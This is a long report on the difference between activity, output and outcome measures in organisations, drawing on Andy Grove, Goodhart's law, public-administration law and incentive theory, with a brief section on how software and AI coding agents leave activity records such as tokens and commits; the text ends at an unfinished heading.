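# Activity and output: how organisations mistake effort for results, and how to judge what an AI system has achieved

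## What activity, output and outcome mean

Organisations can measure what they put into work, what their people do, what the work produces, and whether the result benefits anyone. An activity measure counts what people or machines do, such as sales calls made or lines of code written. An output measure counts what that work delivers to someone outside the unit that did it, such as orders, or software that users can install. The two are easy to confuse in practice, even though the definitions are clearly different. Writers on public administration were trying to separate them in the 1930s, and the same confusion has come back with AI systems, because the people who build and buy them often describe the work by its volume.

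### From hours to customers

An input is whatever goes into the work, such as money, staff hours, materials or computing power. An outcome is the change the output was meant to bring about.

In an invented sales team, five people sell coffee machines to offices. Each works 160 hours a month, so the team's input is 800 hours, which costs the company £24,000 at £30 an hour. In March they make 2,000 calls, which are their activity. The calls bring in 40 orders, which are the output. The company values these orders because it wants offices to keep the machines and go on buying coffee. The outcome is that 30 of the 40 offices are still customers a year later.

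In April the sales manager, who would like more orders, sets a target of 4,000 calls. The team hits it.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Input: hours worked | 800 | 800 |
| Activity: calls made | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Output: orders won | 40 | 40 |
| Outcome: customers still buying a year later | 30 | 24 |

In March, 2% of calls ended in an order. In April the team made twice as many calls, but it had 12 minutes for each instead of 24 and spent less time working out whom to ring, so only 1% ended in an order and the number of orders stayed the same. The rushed calls also sold machines to some offices that didn't really need one, and those offices were more likely to leave. Each order still costs £600, but each customer who stays now costs £1,000, up from £800, so anyone who reads only the call report will wrongly think April went much better than March.

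If the team had spent half of March idle, and the extra calls had gone to offices just as likely to buy, 4,000 calls would have brought 80 orders, and the call report would have looked the same. You can infer output from a count of activity only if you also know the rate at which activity turns into output, and know that the rate held while activity rose. Andy Grove, the Intel executive who wrote *High Output Management* (1983), used the same two quantities when he argued for judging a salesman by the orders he gets rather than the calls he makes.

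The New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General defines efficiency as the relationship of inputs to outputs, and effectiveness as the relationship of outputs to outcomes. By those definitions, the sales team was exactly as efficient in April as in March, but less effective. Calls per hour doubled, but that ratio measures neither efficiency nor effectiveness, because it relates an input (hours) to an activity (calls) rather than to an output.

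Many real measures work this way. In *Management Information and Program Evaluation Systems*, Steiss gives the example of a work standard for people who read electricity meters. If the standard is 200 meters a day, someone who reads 175 has met 87.5% of it. That percentage is useful for a routine job, but the utility can't tell from it whether the readings were right, so Steiss adds that such standards also need a minimum standard of quality.

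### Where the boundaries lie

One unit's output is part of the activity of the organisation as a whole. Orders are the sales team's output because they leave the team and the warehouse has to act on them. But an order is only a step towards the company's output, which is a working coffee machine in somebody's office.

The same thing can be both an output and an input. If a marketing department draws up a list of offices that might want a coffee machine, the list is marketing's output and the sales team's input. The New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General notes that people often use the term "internal outputs" for goods and services that one part of an organisation supplies to another.

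Every department can meet its output target while the organisation delivers nothing extra. For example, marketing can produce longer lists that the sales team ignores, and both departments can still meet their targets. So anyone who calls a number an output needs to say whose output it is and who receives it.

The other end of the chain can also be moved. *Evaluative Research*, Suchman's 1967 book on judging public programmes, discusses a training course. Some evaluators were satisfied if the trainees had learned the lesson, while others wanted proof that they then did a better job. Suchman thought both were right and that they were evaluating objectives at different levels, though one level might be more desirable than the other. That seems correct, and it means "outcome" has no natural stopping point. A better job leads to a better service, and a better service to happier citizens, so evaluators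 have to choose where to stop and should say where.

### The same words in law

These definitions differ from those in US federal law. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, under which federal agencies write performance plans and measure themselves against them, has its own definitions. Those for the Postal Service are still in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Definitions* (2014). They define an "output measure" as "the tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort" and an "outcome measure" as "an assessment of the results of a program activity compared to its intended purpose". The older text for federal agencies, in the section headed *Performance plans*, made the same distinction.

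Under the Act, an agency's count of the calls its staff make is an output measure. The Act has no separate term for a measure of activity, because "output measure" already covers it.

Congress replaced the agencies' section in January 2011 and made things worse. The new section of the U.S. Code, *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011), keeps the old definition of an output measure. It also adds an "efficiency measure", a ratio of inputs to outputs or outcomes, and describes outputs there as the "amount of products or services delivered". The same list of definitions therefore treats an output as something that somebody receives and an output measure as a record of the agency's activity, and an agency could lawfully follow either definition.

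The law requires each agency to measure more than effort, using a balanced set of indicators that includes outcome and customer service indicators where appropriate. But a reader who sees "output" in a federal performance report can't tell from the word alone whether the number measures work done or services delivered.

American auditors have long used clearer terms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress, and its 2005 glossary appears in Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*. The glossary classes the activities a programme conducts as "process", the products and services it delivers as "outputs", and the results of those products and services as "outcomes". The GAO also distinguishes process evaluations, which check whether a programme operates as intended, from outcome evaluations, which examine outputs and outcomes, including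 unintended ones.

New Zealand's Local Government Act 2002 uses "activity" to mean a good or service that a council provides, which nearly everyone else would call an output. The glossary in the New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General's *Appendix 1* warns readers about this, then uses "output" for the goods and services and "activity" in its ordinary sense. Definitions of "outcome" also vary. New Zealand's Public Finance Act 1989, which the Office of the Auditor-General quotes, defines it as a state or condition of society, the economy or the environment and doesn't mention intent, whereas the American definition depends on a comparison with purpose.

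The rest of this report uses these words in the auditors' sense. An activity measure counts what people or machines do. An output measure counts what the work delivers to someone outside the unit, and an outcome measure tracks the change the output was meant to produce. The 1993 Act's "output measures" are usually activity measures by these definitions.

### Effort and results

The distinction is much older than the Act. Ridley and Simon (1938), in *Measuring municipal activities*, surveyed ways for a city to appraise its own administration, and separated a department's effort from its results. The hours that a street-cleaning crew works are effort, and the cleanliness of the streets is a result. The streets can stay dirty even when the crew works long hours.

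Clarence Ridley ran the International City Managers' Association. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, was a 22-year-old graduate student working on the side as Ridley's research assistant, according to Tuttle's article on performance measurement in local government. They began the study in October 1936 and published it chapter by chapter in the journal *Public Management* before it came out as a book. Tuttle, drawing on a career in the field, thinks most city managers gave serious measurement a low priority then and still do.

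Simon also advised administrators to choose the course of action that produces the largest result for a given amount of resources. But an agency can do the wrong thing very efficiently and, as Steiss points out, the rule is not much use until somebody has decided what result they want and how much of it is enough.

Suchman passed on the comparison that evaluating a programme by its effort alone is like counting how many times a bird flaps its wings without asking how far it has flown. The count can mislead in either direction, since a bird in a headwind can flap hard and get nowhere, while a gliding albatross can travel far with few flaps.

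Thorner, an adviser in the US Public Health Service, described how groups reviewing applications for health grants often demanded "end results evaluation". Applicants had to measure the project's effect on the health of the community, and counting activities or services rendered was not enough. This is the right thing to want, but it is a lot to ask of one clinic. A town's health also depends on its jobs, its housing and last winter's flu, so a small project could do excellent work without a detectable effect on it.

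An easier improvement is often to count something one step further along the chain. Steiss suggests that a police force that reports arrests per officer could report how many of those arrests clear the first judicial screening. A city that counts the households it serves could count those satisfied with the service. Neither figure measures public safety or welfare, but both are harder to raise just by doing more.

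### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a count that stands in for something harder to observe. Calls are a proxy for orders, and orders are a proxy for lasting customers. Nobody can run an organisation without proxies, and the Australian Department of Finance's *Measures of outputs, efficiency & effectiveness* allows them in some cases. It also accepts that output measures may be sufficient for a body whose work is advising the government on policy, where the effect of the advice may be too costly to measure reliably.

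Goodhart's law, in its general form, is that a proxy measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, when he noted that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control.

In March, for example, the sales team got no credit for calls themselves. They rang the offices they thought might buy, so the number of calls was a fair guide to the number of orders. In April they got credit for each call. The quickest way to make a call is to ring someone who will hang up straight away, so people made more of those calls, and the link between calls and orders weakened *because* the manager had started to rely on it. The manager could not have foreseen this from March's figures, because there was no target that month.

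The law describes a tendency, which is stronger when people can easily raise the measure without raising the thing behind it. Orders are harder to fake than calls, because a call takes a few minutes and an order needs a customer who agrees to pay. But a salesperson on commission can still talk an office into buying a machine that it will send back within the year. Switching from an activity measure to an output measure therefore reduces the problem, but people can still raise output without improving the outcome.

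### The records that software and AI leave

Software work leaves unusually full records, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes stage by stage. Developers write lines of code. They save a set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which they can later reverse. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main project. Other developers review it, perhaps ask for modifications, and merge it. A release is a packaged version of the software that goes out to users with a version number and a list of changes. AI adds another record, the token, which is a small chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Companies that sell access to models count tokens and bill by them.

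Tokens are an input, because they measure computing power that somebody has paid for, and also a rough measure of activity, because they count text that the model has processed. Lines of code and commits are activity. A merged pull request is an output for the developer who wrote it, because colleagues have accepted it, but it is still activity for the company, because users have received nothing yet. A release is an output for the company too. The outcome is what users then manage to do with the software.

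The choice among these records makes a large difference. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that after developers took up AI coding tools, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, with all generations of tools combined.

The most recent of those tools are AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input, using software such as a web browser or a code editor. Some coding agents work alongside a developer in real time, while others take an assignment and return a finished pull request. The second kind can run up a large token bill and produce many commits overnight, but in the workflow that Demirer and colleagues describe, a person still has to review the pull request before the code becomes part of the project.

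## Andy Grove's argument that activity is not output

In *High Output Management*, Grove (1983) addressed the confusion of activity with output by applying factory methods to the rest of a company's work, including that of its managers. He was president of the chipmaker Intel, where only 8,000 of about 20,000 employees made the products. The rest supervised, billed, recruited, designed, advertised or sold. Grove argued that they also produced something, such as a bill or a page of advertising copy, and that a company could manage their work by its output. His evidence is mostly stories from Intel, which illustrate the idea more than they prove it.

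Grove wrote in chapter 3 that "output and activity are by no means the same thing"; the slogan "motion is not output" is a paraphrase. He had just listed what a manager does all day and agreed that all of it is necessary. His complaint was that managers mistake these activities for the result.

Peter Drucker had made a similar case in *The Practice of Management* (1954), where he told managers to manage by objectives, which means deciding what results a unit should produce and judging it by them. Romani (1997), in *MBO by any other name is still MBO*, credits him with shifting attention from supervising activities to the results of managers' actions. *How it Works* (2009), a short guide to the method, calls the failing Drucker wanted to cure "the activity trap", in which managers get so involved in their current work that they forget its purpose. The guide credits the phrase to Drucker, though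 George Odiorne, another advocate of the method, used it in the title of his book *Management and the Activity Trap* (1974). Grove also recommended managing by objectives, explaining it in chapter 6 with the example of a drive to the airport. If the driver should pass the first town after 10 minutes and hasn't seen it after 20, he is lost, even if he has been driving well.

### The breakfast factory

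Grove had worked as a waiter at college, and the book begins with a waiter who has to serve a three-minute egg, buttered toast and coffee, all hot and at the same time. By chapter 2 the waiter is running a breakfast factory, with separate production lines for eggs, toast and coffee. Grove draws the factory as a black box. Raw materials and labour, including the manager's own, go in, the boiling, toasting and pouring happen inside, and breakfasts come out.

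To draw the box, you have to decide what its output is. For Intel's college recruiting, Grove treated applicants as the input and graduates who had accepted a job as the output. Interviews are labour, so a recruiter who interviews 50 students and hires none has produced nothing. Intel used to lose a lot of money flying students in for plant visits, so it began interviewing them by phone first. A larger share of visits then led to an offer, and Intel needed fewer visits per hire. A manager who counted plant visits might have thought the recruiters weren't working hard enough.

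Grove defines productivity as output divided by the labour needed to generate it, and gives two ways to raise it. People can do the same work faster, or they can change the work so that each piece of activity produces more. He calls the output that a type of activity generates its leverage. Put together, this gives:

output per hour = activity per hour × leverage

The equation is true by definition, so you can't use it to predict whether working faster will help. Grove says that faster work raises output because the output of the box is proportional to the activity inside it. That is roughly right for a kitchen with enough pans, since the fortieth egg boils much like the first. But when the invented sales team doubled its calls per hour in April, its leverage halved and it won no more orders than before. Grove seems to have known that output often isn't proportional to activity, because he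 ends the chapter by warning that trying to increase activity can have the opposite effect.

So Grove puts more weight on leverage. A waiter who can manage two eggs and two toasters at once delivers two breakfasts for almost the same work as one. A programmer who writes in something like English and has a compiler translate it solves many more problems in an hour than one who writes in ones and zeros. In offices, Grove recommends listing every step of a procedure and asking why each one is done. He expects a first attempt to remove 30 to 50 percent of the steps, and reports that Intel removed about 30 percent across a wide range of administrative work. The figure is encouraging, but it measures steps removed rather than work completed.

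Grove's example of activity without output is the American embassy in London, which he had read about in a magazine. About a million Britons applied for visas each year, and the embassy approved 98% of them. Sixty staff processed as many as 6,000 applications a day, and the embassy held at least 60,000 passports at any time. To speed things up, it sorted applications into categories with different processing times, installed boxes for urgent ones and ran advertisements asking tourists to apply early. The sorting gave the staff more work, and the lines outside stayed long. He thought the embassy should check only a sample thoroughly, chosen by set criteria, and approve the rest, just as the tax authorities audit only some returns.

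This would produce more visas per hour. But the embassy was turning down 2% of a million applications a year, or about 20,000, and if it had checked one in ten at random, it would have approved about 18,000 of those. Well-chosen criteria would catch more, and the chance of a check would deter some people from applying. Still, a consul could reasonably reply that the whole purpose of checking is to find the applications to refuse. Grove's solution works only if you already agree that the embassy's output is visas.

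### Orders, calls and paired indicators

In chapter 2, Grove says that any measurement is better than none, but that an effective one covers a unit's output and not just its activity. He includes the rule that a salesman should be judged by orders rather than calls, which he thinks is too obvious to need an argument. He also says that the thing measured should be physical and countable.

Grove compares a manager with indicators to a cyclist, who tends to steer towards whatever he is looking at. If he is right, a bad indicator can be worse than none, as it was for the sales team once its manager started tracking calls. The claim that any measurement is better than none is therefore too strong.

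Grove gives the example of a manager who starts to watch inventory closely. The manager will probably bring stock levels down, which saves money but can leave too little stock to fill customers' orders. Grove's remedy is to pair indicators, so that one shows the effect the manager wants and the other shows the damage from overdoing it. He pairs the level of inventory with the number of shortages, and when shortages rise, the manager knows to stop cutting. For a compiler, he pairs the date on which each piece of software is finished with what the piece can do. Programmers who watched only capability might keep improving the compiler and never finish it, while watching only the date might lead them to rush out one that didn't do its job.

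Paired indicators are a defence against Goodhart's law, because it is harder to manipulate two opposed numbers than one. But they work only if somebody has foreseen the damage that the second number needs to measure. A sales manager who pairs orders with returned machines won't notice the offices that keep the machine in a cupboard and never buy coffee for it. Even with both numbers, somebody still has to decide how many shortages to accept for a given saving.

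Harry Levinson, then teaching at Harvard's business school, had made a broader objection in *Management by Objectives* in 1972, while criticising Odiorne's version of managing by results. He argued that if managers can put figures on only some of a job's results, those results will get most of the attention, whatever anybody says about quality. A paired indicator helps by adding a second figure, but it doesn't cover results that have no figure. Drucker wanted objectives for some of those too, including the development of managers and a company's public responsibility. Levinson thought Drucker's approach was more realistic than Odiorne's, but saw serious problems in measuring such results.

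Orders can mislead too. In chapter 10, Grove describes a group of Intel marketing managers who complained that the salespeople pushed whatever earned them the most commission and bonuses. The marketing departments had caused this themselves by running contests for the sales force, with prizes ranging from cash to exotic trips. The salespeople had limited time, so one division could win orders by taking that time from another, without increasing Intel's total sales.

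Grove's rule looks weakest in his table of output indicators for administrative departments. The table lists vouchers processed for accounts payable, square feet cleaned for the cleaners, sales orders entered for customer service, transactions processed for data entry, people hired for employment, and items managed for inventory control. Most of these are outputs in the auditors' sense, because somebody outside the department receives the processed voucher or the clean floor. But they are poor measures of outcomes. A voucher counts the same even if it was for something nobody needed, and a new employee counts the same even if they leave within a month.

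Several of them also depend mainly on what other people do. Accounts payable processes more vouchers when the rest of the company buys more. Inventory control has more items to manage when somebody orders too much, so a higher count doesn't show that the department did well.

Grove saw part of the problem. He pairs the number of vouchers processed with the errors that auditors or suppliers find, and the floor area cleaned with a rating of the cleaning by a senior manager who has an office in the building. He also wanted these counts for fairly modest purposes, such as comparing the cleaners in two buildings or forecasting how many clerks a department will need. They are good enough for that, but much less useful for deciding whether a department's work is worth doing.

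### What a manager produces

In chapter 3, Grove describes asking a group of Intel's middle managers what a manager's output is. They listed judgments and opinions, direction, allocation of resources, mistakes detected, people trained and developed, courses taught, products planned and commitments negotiated. Grove rejected the entire list because these were activities, or descriptions of what managers do as they try to create a final result.

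The managers' answers are understandable, because a course happens on a particular day in front of a room full of people, and whoever taught it knows that it is done. But people can sit through a course and go on working as before. The 1970 article *Management by Objectives Can Work* describes a training department that launched a huge effort to teach management by objectives. For months afterwards, trainers and others asked for more materials and advice, which the department took as a sign of success. When it later talked to the operating managers, it found that they hadn't really understood the programme and hadn't begun to use it.

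Grove instead defines a manager's output as the output of the organisation he supervises plus the output of the neighbouring organisations he influences. The second part covers specialists with no subordinates. For example, a lawyer who gets a regulatory permit for a drug company allows it to use the results of many years of other people's research.

In Grove's list of outputs, a chip plant manager produces finished silicon wafers, the head of a design group produces working designs that are ready for manufacturing, a school principal produces educated students, and a surgeon produces a healed patient. By the auditors' definitions, the last two are closer to outcomes. The difference matters when assigning blame, because a plant has a good deal of control over whether its wafers work, but a patient can die after a faultless operation.

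The definition also rules out some things that look like products. Intel's planners worked for months on a bound volume called the Annual Plan, and Grove says in chapter 6 that he hardly ever looked at it. To him, the output of planning is the decisions people make and the actions they take as a result. Similarly, he values written reports mainly because they force the writer to be precise, and thinks reading them often matters less.

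To connect what managers do with what their organisations produce, he offers a formula:

manager's output = output of the organisation = L₁A₁ + L₂A₂ + …

Each A is an activity and each L is its leverage. A manager can therefore raise output by working faster, by getting more from each activity, or by spending more time on the activities with the highest leverage. One of Grove's examples is Robin, a finance manager who works out in advance what information Intel's annual planning will need and who has to supply it. This spares perhaps two hundred people confusion. If she waits until planning has started and helps one manager at a time, the same sort of work has much less leverage.

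Leverage can also be negative. A manager who comes to a meeting unprepared wastes everyone else's time, and one who keeps putting off a decision can bring an organisation to a halt. Grove also tells of a manager who became so gloomy about his division's finances that the gloom spread through his staff, until one of them told him what he was doing. In these cases, the manager's activity reduces the organisation's output.

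The formula is a good way to think about a diary, but a poor way to measure anybody. Taken literally, it means that a plant whose manager did nothing all month would make no wafers, when in fact it would probably make quite a lot. A more accurate version would be:

output of the organisation = B + L₁A₁ + L₂A₂ + …

Here B is what the organisation would have produced if the manager had done nothing. Nobody can look up B or the Ls. Grove judges leverage by asking how many people an activity affects, for how long, and whether it supplies knowledge that nobody else has. These questions are sensible, but answering them doesn't give a numerical value for L.

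The definition also counts the same wafers several times. A plant's manager can claim them, and so can the manager's boss, Grove as president, and Cindy, an engineer in the book who sits on a committee that sets procedures for all of Intel's plants. A manager's output, as Grove defines it, is therefore different from the manager's own contribution. A mediocre manager who inherits a superb plant has a larger output than an excellent one who takes over a failing plant.

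Grove partly accepts this. In chapter 13 he says that a reviewer should judge both the manager and the group, because the reviewer has to work out what value the manager adds. In chapter 15 he suggests basing a manager's bonus partly on the supervisor's opinion of the individual, partly on the team's results and partly on the company's results. This limits the harm from getting any one of them wrong, but the supervisor still has to form an opinion. The definition is more useful for the simpler task of stopping managers from offering a full diary as proof that they have achieved anything.

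### The review that Grove got wrong

In chapter 13 of the book, on performance reviews, Grove describes a mistake he made. A manager who reported to him had just had a superb year. Sales had grown, profit margins were good and the products worked. Grove had some misgivings, because too many people were leaving the group and those who stayed were grumbling too much. But he gave little weight to these vague signs when the measurable results were so good, and he wrote a very positive review.

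The next year the organisation's sales stopped growing, its profitability fell, product development ran late and the turmoil among the staff got worse. When Grove wrote the next review, he asked himself how the manager could have deteriorated so quickly, and concluded that the manager had actually done better in the second year. The first year's good figures, which Grove compares to light from distant stars, came from work done earlier and hid the manager's poor performance. Grove decided that the superior rating had been totally wrong.

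Grove explains the mistake by what he calls a time offset. The term comes from the kitchen, where the waiter starts the egg first because it takes longest, then times the toast and coffee to be ready with it. In a review, the offset is the delay between what somebody does and the output that results. Grove puts it at about a year in this case, so the first year's figures reflected the work done the year before.

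The delay can also hide good work. In Intel's early years, Grove had to review a subordinate who was building a production facility from scratch. The facility hadn't made anything yet, and the review couldn't wait until it did. Grove gave the subordinate credit for doing well, even though nobody knew how the facility would turn out.

Grove divides the evidence in a performance review into output measures and internal measures. Output measures cover what a department produces, such as completed designs, sales against quota or a better yield from a production process. Internal measures cover what goes on inside the department, including work that prepares for later periods. For example, a department might be meeting its production goals in a way that will leave its employees disgruntled two months later. Grove has no formula for weighing the two kinds. He says the right split might be 50/50,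 90/10 or 10/90, and might change from one month to the next.

Grove suggests borrowing present value from finance. Suppose an engineer spends part of the year on a design method that will save the company $50,000 two years from now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that saving is worth about $41,000 today. The reviewer can weigh this figure against the delay to this year's product, though the $50,000 it is based on is a guess.

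The mistaken review is only one case, and Grove worked out the explanation afterwards. Superb years usually involve some luck, so a worse one often follows whatever the manager does. The market may also have worsened, and Grove's account doesn't rule out either explanation. The best evidence for his version is that he had noticed the departures and the grumbling before the collapse, although people tend to remember their misgivings more clearly after a disaster. His general point doesn't depend on this one manager, because an annual review that looks only at results will judge the wrong year if those results take a year to arrive.

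Any manager with bad figures can also use a time offset as an excuse, by saying that good ones are on their way. Grove warned against accepting this excuse, a mistake he called the "potential trap". A supervisor once asked him to approve a high rating for a general manager whose unit had lost money, missed its revenue forecast month after month and let its engineering schedules slip. The supervisor argued that the man was an outstanding general manager, knowledgeable and good at handling himself, and that only his organisation had done badly. Grove refused, because he thought the rating would have shown everyone at Intel that they could get ahead by talking and acting like a good manager without performing like one. He was just as strict about promotions, since the people a company promotes become models for everyone else.

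Grove's refusal seems right, but the rule he draws from it, that a manager's rating can't be higher than the organisation's, is too strong. If he had applied it strictly to the manager in the first story, he would have lowered the man's rating in the second year, just when he thought the man was improving. The subordinate with the unfinished facility would have been hard to rate at all. The rule makes more sense if the organisation's rating includes internal measures. The general manager's unit had done badly on those too, so no good work was under way that might have justified the high rating.

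### Why the rule is harder to apply to professional work

Grove concedes in chapter 2 that in professional and managerial work "it becomes very difficult to distinguish between output and activity". His own advice on reviews illustrates the difficulty. He tells the reviewer to ask whether a manager is hiring new people, training the existing ones and doing other things likely to improve the team's output later, although in chapter 3 he had rejected "personnel trained" as an example of a manager's output.

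These two positions are compatible. Training isn't output, but it may be the best evidence available to a reviewer who needs a verdict by December. This means the rule about the salesman covers fewer jobs than Grove's "obviously" suggests. An order usually arrives soon after the calls that led to it, a customer has to agree to it, and it is fairly clear who won it. Few managers, researchers or designers produce anything with all of those features. To assess them, Grove goes back to looking at activity and relies on judgement about which activity matters.

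Grove even scores his readers on their activity. The book ends with a list of assignments, each worth a number of points. Touring part of the company and listing what came of it earns 10 points, and holding a scheduled meeting with each subordinate earns 20. Grove promises that anyone who earns 100 points will be a distinctly better manager. He scored activity because he had no way of seeing what happened in his readers' departments, which is a common and often good reason to do so.

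## Why organisations measure activity, and when they are right to

Many organisations count activity for the same reason as Grove. Their results take years to arrive or depend on things they don't control, while the activity is visible to the manager and easy to count. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office (2013), tells public bodies to measure outcomes, since those are what they are trying to improve. But it accepts that some outcomes are hard to measure, and recommends measuring inputs and outputs as well. According to *Holding accountability to account*, Ridley and Simon concluded in 1938 that numerical measures mostly didn't suit city services, partly because nobody could tell whether a city with better results had better staff or just easier conditions.

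Later writers on management, politics and economics tried to work out how much harm a poor measure does and when a manager should use one anyway.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

V. F. Ridgway collected cases of measures that backfired in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956). Martin, an accounting professor, summarises one case in which managers at a public employment agency judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so the interviewers rushed them and placed very few applicants in jobs. In a law enforcement agency, investigators had a quota of eight cases a month. Near the end of the month they picked the quick, easy cases and left some more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers chasing monthly production records neglected repairs and maintenance.

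A factory's production is usually an output, so output measures can have these problems too. Adding measures doesn't necessarily solve them. Drucker recommended that a business measure itself in eight areas, from market standing to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that this leaves each manager to guess whether a gain in one area is worth a loss in another. Senior managers can set these trade-offs themselves by combining the measures into one score with fixed weights. The Air Force did this, and Ridgway reported lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication.

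Ridgway also thought that people tend to read a measure as a definition of what matters in their job, even if management collects it only for information. A sales manager who puts the call count on a screen out of curiosity might therefore get more calls without setting a target. His cases show that such side effects happen, but not how common they are. They also don't show that the organisations would have done better without the measure, since investigators with no quota might have closed only four cases a month.

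*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (Steven Kerr, 1975) put more of the blame on the people who design rewards. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. Kerr also described an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by the complaints and returned cheques it received. Customers complain about underpayment but seldom about overpayment, so the staff learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. Kerr thought that managers often choose such measures because they want something objective and visible, which good judgement is not. He also suspected that some managers were getting what they wanted and only claimed to hope for something else.

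Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that it can be sensible to reward only one. A university might reward research because lecturers wouldn't do enough of it otherwise, and rely on their liking for students to keep them teaching. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how much they would teach without a reward, and how much of that teaching they would give up once research was better rewarded.

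### What a manager can see

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in *Bureaucracy* (1989) why some agencies rely on activity measures more than others. He sorted agencies by whether managers can observe the work and whether they can observe its results. Wilson called the work "outputs", though by the auditors' definitions it is activity.

| | Managers can observe the results | Managers can't observe the results |
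|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production, such as a tax office | Procedural, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers can't observe the work** | Craft, such as engineers building dams at remote sites | Coping, such as a school or a police patrol |

A tax office can count the returns its clerks process and the money that comes in. The head of an engineering corps can't watch every engineer on a distant river, but can inspect the dam. In both cases the manager can judge the work by its results.

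A peacetime army can't measure its results, because only a war would show whether its soldiers can fight. Its officers can watch every drill and inspect every rifle, so they manage by procedure. There isn't much else they could do, and a well-designed drill probably makes soldiers better at fighting. But an army can keep a useless drill for decades without finding out that it doesn't work.

Schools and police forces have a harder problem. A head teacher sees only a few lessons and can't easily separate what pupils learned at school from what they would have learned anyway. Counting lesson plans measures only a small part of the work, and teachers can raise the count without teaching any better. Wilson's categories explain why organisations like these count activity, but they don't show that the counts are any good.

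Wilson (1993) argued in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that the crime rate in a large city depends only partly on the police, so researchers look for substitutes, which nearly always measure process. These substitutes, such as response times, arrest rates and the share of crimes cleared up, may have no connection with how safe the city is.

Wilson proposed instead that the police measure results on a much smaller scale. They could pick a bar where fights keep breaking out, or a bus stop that people avoid because of aggressive beggars, and try to fix it. They could pay a resident to count, at set times, the suspected drug dealers and people sleeping on the street, and survey the neighbours by phone before and after. This would give them a result that they could plausibly have caused. Some of the trouble may move a few streets away, though he cited evidence that much less than all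 of it usually moves. A before-and-after count can also mislead, because a cold month will clear a bus stop without any help from the police. They would therefore need to watch similar places where they had changed nothing.

Wilson also thought that good managers spend a lot of time looking around and talking to people. A manager who visits classrooms, for example, has less need to count lesson plans. Wilson believed that the heads of private organisations spend more time this way than public officials do, partly because their pay and jobs depend more on spotting problems early.

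Results can be hard to judge an organisation by, often because nobody knows who caused them. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (2020) quantified Wilson's idea by coding more than 20,000 objectives that US federal agencies set out in their reports from 2000 to 2012. It classed an objective as observable if the agency's own programmes could account for meeting it, and as unobservable if success depended on other people or on social and economic conditions. The murder rate is unobservable by that test, even though anyone can look it up. The coding also shows that one agency can have objectives of both kinds, which suggests that measures should be chosen for each objective rather than for the agency as a whole.

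### Two tasks and one measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best way to pay a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. This can be true even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output. Earlier models of incentives mostly gave the worker a single task, and they implied that employers should link pay to performance much more often than they do.

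One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to concentrate on whatever was in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Both can be right, because pay affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

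An employer who wants more of a task done can pay for it, or can pay less for the tasks that compete with it. If the employer can't measure the task, as with creative teaching, only the second method is available. So the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the tasks that compete with it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee, and doesn't mind how those hours are split between working carefully and finishing by the agreed date. The homeowner can check the date but can't measure the care. With a fixed fee, the builder will divide the hours however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing early, every hour spent on careful work reduces that bonus, so the builder will spend all 40 hours on speed. If a careless renovation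 is worth nothing to the homeowner, a fixed fee alone would have been better.

They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check the quality. Another explanation they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline.

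The result is so extreme because the builder is indifferent between the two kinds of work. A builder who takes pride in careful work would keep doing some of it despite the bonus. Doing one task can also make another easier. Rewarding test scores is a better idea if teaching basic skills reduces the effort of teaching pupils to think.

The completion date is an output, so the builder's case shows the danger of rewarding any partial measure too strongly, including the kind Grove preferred. It also helps explain why employers monitor activity so closely. An employer who can't safely pay for results can still limit what else people do with their time. In the model, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands during the day than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to get back to work. Timesheets and rules against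 second jobs make most sense where results are hard to reward.

An employer can also put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and those that are hard to measure into another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. The first worker can then have strong incentives, because they have no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect, while the second gets a fixed wage. In a sales team, one person could find new customers on commission and another could look after existing ones on a salary.

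Some of the evidence fits the theory. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each person sold, and this difficulty predicted the choice better than any other factor in the research that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales, so they gained a great deal from selling more, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The theory accounts for this difference because a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to protect it. But people who buy a franchise may also differ from those who take a salaried job, so the comparison is only suggestive.

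### When a noisy result is worse than a call count

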